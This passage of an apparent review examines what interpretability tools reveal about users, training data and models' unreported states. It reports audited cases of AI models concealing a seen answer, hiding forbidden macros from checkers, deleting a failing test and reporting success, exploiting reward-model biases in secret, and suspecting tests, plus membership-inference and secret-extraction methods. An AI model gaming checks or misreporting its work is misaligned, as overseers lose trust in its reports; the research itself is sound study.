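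Even the 61% came from a favourable selection, because the researchers kept only conversations in which two requests, for a biography summary and for an obituary, led the model to assume the same gender. Suitable requests were hard to find because the request itself can determine which gender the model seems to assume. When they asked for a story about the user, the model almost always made the main character female. They found no suitable requests for the 70B model, whose decoder matched the actual gender only 47% of the time.

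An experiment by Choi and colleagues gives better evidence that the decoder tracks something the model uses. They identified neurons linked to France, India and South Korea and artificially strengthened them. The model's answers shifted towards the chosen country, and the decoder's readings changed with them, although the decoder had not been trained on such interventions.

The same lab later showed that a short list of concepts can be enough to reveal a trait. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder to reduce each activation to 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. A decoder then answers questions using only those concepts. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit the question. After enough training, the system answered questions about gender and age roughly as well as a decoder that read the full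 activations, although the researchers had left both traits out of its question-answering training.

One of their examples shows how information about a trait can spread through a conversation. The system message stated that the user was a woman, and the user then asked what might help with brain fog. The decoder received activations only from the question, which contained no sign of gender, but the active concepts still included one for words such as "she" and "girl" because attention had carried the information forward. In a similar example with a male user, the relevant concepts were about the names Jeff and Luis. Someone checking a list of concepts for references to gender could easily miss those.

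Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found for three Claude models that descriptions from natural language autoencoders (NLAs) became more informative during training, including about users' gender and occupation. A reader could also infer these traits from the context, so the results don't show how much an NLA adds to a careful reading of the text.

The case in which Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian also shows that a reading can accurately reflect what the model inferred about a user even when that inference is wrong. The model had relied on spurious clues, and the researchers traced the fault to training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies in the original language. The descriptions helped the researchers find the fault, but they were poor evidence of the users' first languages.

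### Conversations with real demographic labels

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on what an analyst could learn. It uses two collections of real conversations in which participants had reported their own traits. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries. The Community Alignment Dataset supplied 26,521 conversations in English with 1,220 people in India and the United States.

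The researchers first gave the text of the PRISM conversations to Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, and asked it to identify seven traits. Kimi scored higher than a baseline of always choosing the most common category on only two of the seven, gender (58.6 against 49.8) and English proficiency (70.4 against 58.9). For education, it scored 33.0 against the baseline's 59.7. It chose common categories, such as "male" and "native speaker", too often.

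The researchers also trained linear probes on activations from Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. No participant's conversations appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probes could not score well by identifying individual participants. In some of the later layers, the probes generally did slightly better than guessing. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases and has a maximum of 100. The highest scores were around 40 when a probe chose among all the categories of a trait, and around 70 when it chose between two equally common groups, where guessing would score about 50.

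Conversation topics may explain some of this limited success. In PRISM, younger people discussed job searches more often, and women discussed recipes more often. A probe that detects the topic could therefore predict age or gender better than chance even if the model does not represent either trait.

The researchers also tested whether the models' advice depended on users' demographics by adding questions about salaries, benefits, law, medicine and politics to the end of each conversation. The topic of the conversation mattered more than the user's demographic group. When two users discussed different topics, Gemma's salary recommendations differed by an average of $1,678 if they were in the same group and $1,681 if they were in different groups. When they discussed the same topic, the averages were $1,494 and $1,508. This suggests that beliefs about demographics don't drive much of the variation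 in advice, at least in these models.

These results probably understate what some analysts could learn. Each test used a single conversation, and in most Community Alignment conversations, participants started from a prompt written for them. The researchers turned off Kimi's extended reasoning to save compute and trained probes only on the two smallest models. They also cite earlier work in which language models inferred traits from social media posts almost as well as people did. An assistant that remembers many conversations with the same person would have much more evidence for inferring their traits.

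### When the text already reveals the trait

One objection to treating these readings as a privacy problem is that a model computes its activations from its input, so they can't contain more information about a user than the conversation does, apart from what the model learned in training. Garg's results support this objection in practice, at least for role-played conversations. An auditor who is already allowed to read the transcripts could learn the same traits by reading carefully or running a simple classifier.

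The scale at which probes can work is a common concern, but it applies to automated profiling in general and gives little reason to single out interpretability tools. A probe can score a million conversations, more than any auditor could read, but a classifier that counts words can do the same without access to the model.

The argument that these tools reduce the work of inferring traits is somewhat stronger. A company running a model computes the activations anyway. For an activation with 4,096 entries, a linear probe needs only about 4,096 multiplications to produce a score, a tiny fraction of the computation the model does for each token. Decoders also reduce the analyst's work, because they can answer questions about traits for which nobody has trained a probe. But anyone who has the text can ask an ordinary language model the same questions. The practical difference is greatest for broad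 scans, which may reveal a user's gender or occupation when nobody chose to look for it.

The objection fails when the analyst has activations but not the text. Recovering the wording can require the model's weights or activations at many positions, but reading a trait may take only one activation and a trained probe. Researchers who study the psychology of authors already use activations for similar purposes. Soni, Chitale and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations*, note that models built to assess information about authors rely mainly on hidden states. Removing the sentence that states a trait isn't enough to hide it, because activations from later sentences can still reveal it, as the question about brain fog shows.

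Analysts who have only the activations also can't easily notice mistakes, because they can't check the transcript to see why a user was identified as, say, Russian. In the selected PRISM conversations, the Transluce decoder was wrong about the participant's gender in roughly four cases out of ten. Errors are especially likely for rare traits, where even an accurate probe may flag more people who lack the trait than people who have it. A false reading can harm someone if it enters a record about them, and data protection law may treat an inferred religion or ethnicity as sensitive even if the person never stated it. Any such record should therefore describe the reading as the output of a tool applied to a model.

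## What scans reveal about training data

Interpretability tools can also disclose information about people who never used the model but whose data helped to train it. A tool may show that a particular record was in the training data or reveal some of what the data contained. The evidence is clearest when a tool displays training records or when researchers planted the information themselves. It is much weaker for an ordinary person whose details appear in the web text used to train a language model.

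### Explanations that give away membership

Membership inference tests whether a given record was in a model's training data. The attacker already has the record and learns only that a developer used it, but that fact can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone whose record was in the data has that disease.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, made the first extensive study of whether explanations help such attacks. They examined feature attributions, which are lists of numbers showing how strongly each part of an input influenced a prediction. Write φ(x) for the attribution of a record x. Their attack classifies x as a member if

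Var(φ(x)) ≤ τ

where Var measures how much the entries vary and τ is a threshold. The attacker can choose τ by training similar models on similar data. The attack works because training tends to push the model's decision boundary, the border between inputs that it assigns to different classes, away from the training records. Near the boundary, a small change to the input can change the prediction, so the entries of φ(x) are large and uneven. Training records usually lie further away and have smaller entries.

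The attack did better than guessing on shopping histories and hospital stays, which had hundreds or thousands of features per record. It failed on photographs, where attributions varied too much from image to image, and on two datasets with few features, where the models had not overfitted. If the attacker knew the model's loss on a record (how wrong its prediction was), the explanation did not improve the attack.

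Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, developed a stronger attack on image classifiers. The attacker trains many similar models, some with the target record and some without. For each model, the attacker computes one number from the explanation of that record, such as the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The attacker then computes the same number, v, for the real model and compares how likely it is under each assumption:

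Λ = p(v | record in the training data) / p(v | record not in the training data)

A large Λ indicates membership. On a standard set of small photographs, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-members, the attack identified 9.3% of members. An attack based on the loss identified 5.4%, and the older variance threshold identified about 0.1%, no better than chance. The results ranged from about 1% of members for traffic signs to about 20% for pictures of food.

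The reliability of such a flag depends on what share of the candidates are members. At the rates for the small photographs, about 99% of flags are correct if half of the candidates are members, but fewer than 10% are correct if only one candidate in a thousand is. In most tests, the attack did little better than guessing on models fine-tuned with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single record.

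Some explanation tools are easy to attack because they present training records as explanations. Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026), in *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, designed attacks on seven explanation tools and tested them on small tables of heart-disease and census records. All seven tools can reveal whether a record was in the training data, and four can reveal whole training records. One of them responds to each query with the most similar training records. If the queried record was in the training data, it appears as its own nearest neighbour, so the membership attack on this tool was right every time.

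Another tool shows only curves, but an attacker can still reconstruct records from them. For each feature in a person's training record, it plots how the model's prediction would change if that feature had a different value. All of a person's curves pass through the model's actual prediction for that person. An attacker who can match up one person's curves finds this shared prediction and reads off the feature value at which each curve reaches it. This attack recovered many records when the model was a neural network, whose predictions were nearly unique, but it never worked on decision trees, which predicted only 0 or 1.

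These studies used image classifiers and models of tabular data, so their success rates don't apply to language models. They show that a tool can expose training data either by displaying it or by revealing that the model responds differently to records it was trained on.

### Probing a language model for familiar text

A language model may also process a text differently if it saw that text in training. Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024), in *LUMIA*, tested whether probes can detect this. They ran known members and non-members through a model and averaged each text's activations over its n tokens:

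A_ℓ(x) = (1/n) Σ a_ℓ(t_j)

Here a_ℓ(t_j) is the activation for token t_j at layer ℓ. For each layer, they trained a small classifier on these averages to tell members from non-members, and reported the layer with the highest AUC.

The AUC reached 0.99 on WikiMIA, a popular test set of Wikipedia text. However, the member texts in WikiMIA are older than the non-members, so a classifier can succeed by detecting what period a text comes from. Simple heuristics from earlier work had already scored 0.987.

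The researchers also used Mimir, a collection of test sets that vary in how much wording the non-members share with the members. In the harder version, up to 80% of a non-member's 13-word sequences could also appear in members. In the easier version, the limit was 20% of its 7-word sequences. The table compares the probes' AUCs with those of the best of four methods that use only the model's outputs, all tested on a 12-billion-parameter version of the open model Pythia.

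| Source of the texts | Best output method, harder version | Probe, harder version | Probe, easier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| General web pages | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Medical abstracts | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Computer code | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

The large gains in the easier version suggest that the probes mostly detect differences between the two groups of texts, since the model's memory of a medical abstract doesn't depend on which other abstracts it is compared with. Even the scores near 0.6 may be slightly too high, because each test used only about 400 texts and choosing the best of several dozen layers can raise a useless probe's score above 0.5. Computer code is the clearest exception, with a score of 0.77.

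In *AttenMIA*, Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) tested whether membership can be detected from attention patterns, which record how much each position in a text draws on the others. They expected attention to be more concentrated when the model read members, and to change more when they removed words. Their method caught 87.9% of members at a false-alarm rate of 1% on WikiMIA, but date differences between members and non-members may explain much of that result. They also found differences between members and non-members in computer code from Mimir, which is better evidence that attention contains some information about membership.

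The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats attacks that use a model's internal signals as one of four families of membership inference. All four require the candidate text. An analyst who scans a model for signs of deception will not discover by accident that a particular letter was in the training data, because that would take the letter itself and a probe trained for membership inference.

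The same probes could protect people whose work or data a developer used without permission. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues present their method as a contribution to transparent audits, and they name sensitive and copyrighted material as typical targets. An author could ask an auditor with access to a model's activations to check whether the model was trained on their book. But at an AUC of 0.6, a positive result for a single text would be weak evidence, and the author would need more.

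### Passages displayed with SAE features

Sparse autoencoders disclose text in a simpler way, because tools for exploring their features usually display the passages that activate each feature most strongly. These passages are actual text from a corpus, so the reader doesn't have to infer anything from a score. Public feature browsers such as Neuronpedia let anyone read them for open models.

Researchers can run any text through the model to find examples, so the corpus is not necessarily the model's training data. If they use public web pages, the display reveals little that a search engine would not, although it gathers scattered passages on one subject. The risk is greater with private text. Examples for a feature that represents meningitis symptoms are harmless if they come from an encyclopedia, but if they came from messages to a medical chatbot, they would be patients' accounts of their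 illnesses. An analyst who looked up the feature while investigating one conversation would then read other people's messages.

Rare features need particular care, since a feature that responds to an unusual name or condition may have only a few examples, all about the same person. Shokri and colleagues found a similar pattern in explanations that cite influential training records. Unusual records influence a model more, so these explanations are more likely to expose data from minorities.

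### What fine-tuning leaves behind

Developers often fine-tune a general model on a smaller, private dataset, and an interpretability tool may reveal what that dataset was about. The activation oracles that recovered facts about invented people are one example.

The oracles' accuracy of about 14% on open models is hard to interpret because nobody knows how much of the information the activations contained. Karvonen and colleagues trained the open models on 500 synthetic biographies and interviews for each person, far more than most people's data would provide. Even so, the models' knowledge was fragile. They answered open-ended questions about these people with over 80% accuracy but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. In a related dataset, linear probes had recovered only 25% of the attributes.

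Asking the model directly therefore revealed much more than reading its activations did. The oracle matters mainly when a model refuses to answer or its developer has trained it to conceal information.

A second method compares a fine-tuned model with the original. The analyst runs both on the same prompt and subtracts one activation from the other:

δ = h_fine-tuned − h_original

Because the prompt affects both activations, much of its contribution cancels out, and δ mostly reflects what fine-tuning changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) presents a tool for reading these differences and reports that training on a narrow subject changes activations in ways an analyst can easily read. Mixing general conversations into the training data reduces this effect.

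Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on such differences. They fine-tuned two open models on each of three kinds of bad advice, about finance, extreme sports and medicine, and made half of the training data ordinary chat to weaken the traces. They then asked the oracle for an open-ended description of the differences. An auditing agent, an AI system that investigates another model, used the oracle's answers to form a hypothesis. The average score was 2 out of 5, which meant the agent had identified the subject of the fine-tuning. In one case, it recognised risky financial advice although the prompt had nothing to do with money. Minder and colleagues' method scored about the same, but it needed tuning for each task.

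Someone with both versions of a model could use this approach to learn what kind of private data a company trained on, and many companies start from a public model. But the experiment recovered the subject of a dataset, not individual records. Karvonen and colleagues also caution that commercial training changes a model in many ways at once, which may make any single trace harder to read.

### From a broad scan back to the data

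A broad scan can reveal faults in training data that developers had no reason to look for. In the best-documented case, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language.

In the Russian conversation that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied, references to Russian appeared in the natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions before the user's mention of vodka. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so the word doesn't seem to explain why the model thought the user's first language was "really" Russian.

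They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and searched the descriptions for the names of languages. In each conversation, the descriptions named the language of the reply well before the model began to use it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The mentions were therefore not random.

This pattern led the researchers to suspect the mismatched training examples described earlier, in which a translated prompt came with an untranslated reply. Such examples would teach the model to look for subtle signs of a user's native language and answer in it. They searched the training data and found such examples. The explanation is well supported, but the researchers did not report retraining the model without these examples to confirm it.

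The NLA's descriptions pointed to a false belief about the user but did not quote the faulty training examples. The researchers worked out what data could have produced that belief, and they could check their idea only because they had the training data. An outsider who read the same descriptions might have guessed that something was wrong with the data but could not have confirmed it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also studied a case in which the descriptions directly named something in the training data. They examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. Its training data included synthetic documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The study supposedly found 52 biases in these scores, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training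 taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal this.

The researchers trained an NLA for this model on general text that contained none of the synthetic documents. They used it to describe the activation at the start of the assistant's reply to each of nine prompts, including a direct question about hidden goals and a request for an omelette recipe. As the NLA's training progressed, its descriptions generally mentioned reward-model bias more often, and some named the Oxford study.

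Removing sensitive documents from an NLA's training text therefore does not guarantee that the NLA won't mention them. This is probably because both halves of the NLA started as copies of the model under investigation, which had learned about the study from the documents. The name could have come from the activation, the verbalizer's memory, or both. Its source matters for understanding the model, but the reader learns about the documents either way.

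In earlier work on the same model, auditing agents succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the synthetic documents but failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that SAEs like the first may work partly as a complicated search engine for their training data. Their own SAE, trained on general text, had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. In their audits, the NLA helped agents find the cause of the behaviour without access to the training data.

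The result also depended on the layer. Output from an NLA trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. The researchers could recognise the Oxford study because they knew about the documents. An analyst without that knowledge would have had to check whether the study was real, part of the training data or fabricated in the output.

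The training had also made the study central to the model's behaviour. A private person's address that appears on only one web page would probably leave a much fainter trace, and neither of these cases shows that an NLA could recover it.

### How much personal data a model remembers

A scan can extract a person's details from a model only if the model has retained them. Earlier studies often treated a correctly reconstructed e-mail address or phone number as proof that the model had memorized it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested whether the models were instead inferring these details from clues in the prompt.

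They measured how much of the answer the prompt already gives away:

c(s, p) = LCS(s, p) / |s|

Here, s is the target, such as an e-mail address, and p is the prompt. LCS is the length of the longest unbroken string of characters found in both s and p, and |s| is the length of the target. If the target is "anna.berg@gmail.com" and the prompt contains "anna.berg", the prompt reveals 9 of the target's 19 characters, so c is about 0.47. The rest is easy to guess because many people use Gmail. The researchers adjusted the measure for e-mail addresses and phone numbers, and calculated success rates separately for prompts with few clues.

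Researchers tested three multilingual models in 32 languages. The models' training data was public, so the researchers could check which details it contained. In the first test, they gave each model the 100 tokens that came before an e-mail address or phone number in the training data. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of the e-mail addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The researchers also scored how much each prompt gave away the answer. This clue score averaged 0.90 for the e-mail addresses the model got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. The prompt often contained a fax number that differed from the phone number by only a digit or two. When the researchers kept only prompts with scores below 0.5, the success rate fell to nearly zero.

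Giving the models a person's name and asking for their e-mail address worked about 0.06% of the time. Around 80% of the successes were Gmail addresses or similar, and most of them were close to the person's name. With strong enough clues, the models could also reconstruct addresses that had never been in their training data. A correct guess still reveals someone's address, but removing that person from the training data would not prevent the guess.

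The researchers also asked the models for lists of email addresses and phone numbers without naming anyone. The largest model's true positive rate was below 0.3%, and many of the addresses were generic ones beginning with "info" or "service", but the output included 2,074 real phone numbers. Even a low rate can affect many people when a model produces a lot of text.

Eight membership inference methods mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on texts containing personal data, which is close to guessing and similar to many of the probe results on the harder test sets. Together, these findings are good evidence that some earlier studies overestimated how much personal data models memorise. They don't show that the risk is negligible for current models, because earlier research found that memorisation increases with model size and with how often a text is repeated, and the models in this study were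 small by current standards. The study also left out fine-tuning, where private data is more likely to appear.

Luo and colleagues examined only the models' outputs, not their activations, so their results do not set a limit on what an interpretability tool could recover. Altering a model's activations, rather than only reading them, can also extract memorised personal data.

Studies of interpretability tools need the same control for clues, since a verbalizer may guess a person's country from the name alone. Karvonen and colleagues used a shuffled version of their invented biographies, so that a name was little help in guessing a person's country or favourite food. Their score of 14% is therefore stronger evidence of stored knowledge than a higher score on real people with predictable details would be.

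## What scans reveal about states the model does not report

Activations also represent things about the model's own task and situation, such as a plan or a suspicion, that never appear in its answer. To write each token, a model turns its final activation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks a token. Information in the activations can affect those probabilities, and so shape the answer, without being stated in it, while anything that doesn't affect them leaves no trace in the text.

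Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an example from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. A simulated user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the result, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

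A model may leave something out without hiding it. If a user asks a model to fix a program, it has no particular reason to add that the request looks like a test. A model may also leave something out of its answer but include it in the reasoning text it writes first. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic's report on its tests of that model, describes a session in which an early version accidentally saw an answer it was not supposed to see. The model submitted the answer without disclosing this, and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. In its reasoning text, it stated the aim of looking "tight but not implausibly tight", so a reader could have caught the deception without an interpretability tool. These tools add the most when neither the answer nor the reasoning mentions the state.

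### Signs that a model suspects a test

Developers want to know whether a model recognises their tests, because it might behave better in a test than in ordinary use. The system card calls this awareness "verbalized" if the model's response or reasoning mentions being in an evaluation, and "latent" if a tool that reads the activations suggests it. Unverbalized awareness is latent awareness that the text does not mention.

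To measure latent awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens per transcript from the model's own responses, excluding tool calls. They counted a transcript as aware if the automated grader flagged at least one of the 50 descriptions. The grader had to flag descriptions that referred to a test but not those that only described a test-like task. For example, it counted "Consistent with swebench task format" but not "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code". Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time.

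Anthropic reports signs that the model was aware of being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks. The rate was 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, although the model never said it suspected a test. The rate was under 1% on ordinary user conversations. It exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

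These percentages depend partly on how many tokens the researchers read. Suppose the grader would flag a share q of all the descriptions in a transcript. If the sampled tokens are independent, the chance of flagging the transcript is

1 − (1 − q)^50

The chance is about 5% when q is 0.1% and about 22% when q is 0.5%. Reading more tokens would raise both figures even if the model stayed the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the rates only to compare one test or condition with another. A rate of 26% doesn't mean that the model was 26% confident it was being tested.

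Sampling can also miss a suspicion that the model states openly. In one evaluation, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Here the NLA method found awareness of being tested less often than a grader that read the text. The model's remarks about being tested were a small part of a response several thousand tokens long, and descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not reflect them.

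For Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead took NLA readings at a fixed position, the colon after the word "Assistant" at the start of each turn. It first removed scenarios that mentioned evaluation or monitoring. Of the remaining turns in its automated audits, 7.6% showed awareness, which the model mostly did not verbalize, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Only seven of about 2,700 turns from internal coding sessions showed latent awareness. A probe built for the same purpose was noisy and agreed only weakly with the NLA readings, so Anthropic had more confidence in the cases that both methods flagged.

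The readings differ between tests and ordinary use, which is good evidence that they track something about how the model represents tests. The researchers also checked that the readings moved as expected when they manipulated the model's suspicion. The difference is weaker evidence of concealment, because SWE-bench is public and widely discussed, and a model can recognise its format from training, as it would a famous poem.

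A developer could instead ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer NLAs because a later question relies on the model being honest and lets it combine clues that it had not combined while answering. A verbalizer can also combine clues that the model had not. In a summary of the work on activation oracles, Anthropic gives the example of a model that has noticed several things about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics might draw that conclusion itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that an NLA is less prone to this because it receives only one activation, not the whole conversation.

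### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader often scores a model's work, and the model can learn to produce what the grader rewards instead of doing the task. Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card describes two training transcripts in which NLA descriptions referred to a grader that the model never mentioned.

In one, the instructions told the model not to use macros, which are small programs that automate steps in a document. It used macros anyway and put an unused variable, No_macro_used=True, at the top of its script. The descriptions at that variable included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" and "possibly to cheat detection". In the other, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its repair broke a sixth test, so it deleted the file containing that test and reported success without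 mentioning the deletion. Around 10% of the tokens had descriptions that referred to a grader, including a worry about being penalised for the deletion.

The second case is less surprising than the first, because the model's instructions said that most of its reward would come from passing the tests. SAE features gave partial support. One that responded to knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, but no feature for graders appeared, which Anthropic attributes to the limits of its SAEs. Anthropic called the phenomenon rare and did not test whether representing a grader affected the model's behavior. In both cases, an attentive reader could have found the misconduct in the transcript, since the macros and the deletion were visible, but the descriptions added a possible motive.

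A toy experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provides evidence that such a representation can affect behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a line in the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers altered its activations to represent a penalty instead of a reward, it gave odd numbers more often. But the behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur when they sent the same prompt through the public version of the service.

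In the system card for a later model, Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, which the model does not always verbalize. Estimates based only on what the model writes would therefore be too low for both.

### An audit for a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs help an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model. The target was the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 described in the previous section, which had learned about biases in reward models from invented documents and then learned to exploit those biases in secret. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no information about earlier work on this target. In each run, the agent could question the target, use the tools the researchers allowed, and submit one report.

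A report succeeded if it identified the root cause, which meant showing that the target knew of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. An agent could do this by naming the fictitious Oxford study, finding training documents that described the biases, or finding internal evidence that the target labelled its own behaviour as an example of one. Listing many odd behaviours was not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric that two researchers adjusted until its verdicts matched their own on 22 reports. They added the rule about internal evidence because an older rubric gave such evidence too little credit.

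Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs when they had an NLA and in under 3% when they did not, even if they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the target model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions across the reply, and found the behaviour labelled as a known reward-model bias.

The gain is large in relative terms, but an agent with an NLA still failed more than four times out of five. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours agents found. The researchers also trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work on the same target had located a feature for reward-model bias, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have that guidance. When agents could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, a query such as "reward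 model" found those documents almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit.

### Secrets that belong to the developer

Some of what a model does not report is confidential to the company that built or deployed it, such as its system prompt. Pan and colleagues gave their LatentQA decoder activations from only the user's message, and it still answered questions about the system prompt, scoring 10.8 percentage points above a baseline. Attention had carried information from the system prompt into the activations for the user's message, as it did with the user's gender in the brain-fog example. Such decoders are typically trained on questions about the assistant's tone or persona, so a correct answer can reveal what the instructions ask for without revealing their wording.

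Karvonen and colleagues tested models that had learned to protect secrets. For the secret-word test, they used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each with its own word, such as "gold" or "moon". The word did not appear in the training data, and 90% of that data was ordinary chat, again to weaken the traces of the training. The researchers used prompts designed to draw out each model's word, collected the activations while the model gave a harmless reply, and asked the oracle one question. The oracle succeeded only 21% of the time. It was not trained to express uncertainty, so it often answers even when it has little evidence.

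Another experiment used a setup closer to a hidden system prompt. The researchers tested a version of Llama 3.3 70B that followed extra instructions given in encoded form and had learned never to reveal them. The oracle recovered the secret 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. An ordinary prompting trick, starting a user message with words like "The secret is" and letting the model finish it, worked better than both. A company that wants to protect its instructions should therefore guard against clever prompts as well as people who can read activations.

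Models trained to know a user's gender but deny knowing it were easier to read. An oracle trained only on questions about system prompts correctly identified the gender 91% of the time with the best training settings, but only 65% with the next best. A model's refusal to disclose something gives little protection against someone who has access to its activations.

### Sought and incidental findings

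Most of the findings in this section answered a question that researchers had chosen in advance. They looked for signs that a model suspected it was being tested, told the auditing agents to find a root cause, and asked the oracles for a secret. The arithmetic case started with a fault that behavioural tests had already found. The best example of a finding nobody was looking for is still Claude Opus 4.6's mistaken belief that a user was a native Russian speaker.

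The grader reasoning falls somewhere in between. An auditor has good reason to examine a transcript in which a model broke an instruction, but an NLA description can mention a grader even if nobody asked about graders. One description from the macro transcript referred to what "the grader likely checks". Such a description may also reveal something about the developer's training methods, or only the model's guess about them.

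Following up on a finding that researchers were looking for can also incidentally reveal information about a person. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scanned 50 internal coding sessions as a comparison, the grader flagged two, which turned out on inspection to be conversations about designing evaluations. The scan was meant to measure the model, but checking the flags showed the researchers what two users had been working on. The information was harmless and the sessions came from inside the company, but the same check on a customer's conversation could expose anything the customer had discussed.

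### Whether reading a model could wrong it

Some philosophers count surveillance among the safety methods that could wrong an AI system that merits moral consideration, much as reading a person's diary without permission is usually wrong even if the person never finds out. If a model has interests, one of them might be controlling who learns about the states it doesn't report. NLAs expose such states, and a model has no way to refuse. On this view, a developer would need a good reason for each scan.

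Whether any model has interests is disputed. *AI Welfare Risks*, a paper accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, argues that under every major theory of well-being, there is a realistic possibility that near-future AI systems will have welfare. It concludes that protecting them would be in partial tension with safety. But the harms it identifies come from reinforcement learning and restrictions on behaviour, which change a model or limit what it can do, and reading a copied activation does neither.

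The argument from surveillance can fail even if models have interests. Privacy matters to people partly because others can use what they learn to embarrass, exclude or control them, and it isn't clear that a model can suffer any of this. A defender could reply that developers use what they learn, for instance to retrain the model, and that the model might object. But then the possible wrong is in how developers use the information, not in reading the model's internal states. Developers also have a strong safety reason to read those states, since a model that conceals a dangerous objective could harm many people.

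Models' statements about themselves are inconclusive. Anthropic interviewed Mythos Preview three times after giving it internal documents about its development. Its estimates of the probability that it is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally, ranged from 5% to 40%. In at least two interviews, it objected to training in faulty environments, to training on data that describes its reports about itself, and to undisclosed changes to its values or behaviour. These objections did not include the reading of its activations, although in other interviews it expressed concern about researchers altering them. In 83% of a larger set of automated interviews, the model warned that its statements about itself might be unreliable because training had produced them.

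Scanning a model might serve its interests. Anthropic uses probes for emotion concepts in its welfare assessments, partly to check whether a model represents more negative emotion than it expresses. In one reply, Mythos Preview described "something that functions like resistance". A language model judging the text found almost no negative emotion, but the probe for depression-related concepts read two standard deviations above its average. Anthropic does not treat such readings as evidence for or against experience, since the same probes respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters. But if a model could suffer without reporting it, banning scans of its activations would remove one way to find out.

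The case for a model's privacy depends on whether models have interests, which nobody has established, and whether privacy is one of them. A developer who wants to allow for that possibility can state a narrow purpose before each scan, a precaution that also protects users.

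## When a scan reports something that is not there

A false report can harm a person as much as a true one. If a scan wrongly marks a user as suicidal or as a supporter of a terrorist group, the company may close the account or call the police, and whoever reads the record later is likely to believe it. The user may never learn that the record exists, and one who does may struggle to prove that the tool misinterpreted the model's activations.

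A false report can also harm someone who took no part in the conversation. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for an open model. The text stated the real name behind a performer's stage name, and the NLA's description contained three names that were not in the text. An invented name can belong to a real person, whom an analyst might then look up.

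A report can be wrong about a user even if the tool works properly, because the model itself may be wrong, as when Claude Opus 4.6 mistook a user for a Russian speaker. The failures below instead come from the tool or from how the analyst uses it.

### Invented details in NLA descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked which kinds of claims NLAs get wrong. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts and had a smaller Claude model pick out the claims that the text could confirm or refute. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about specific details, such as names and quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims were similarly related to the text.

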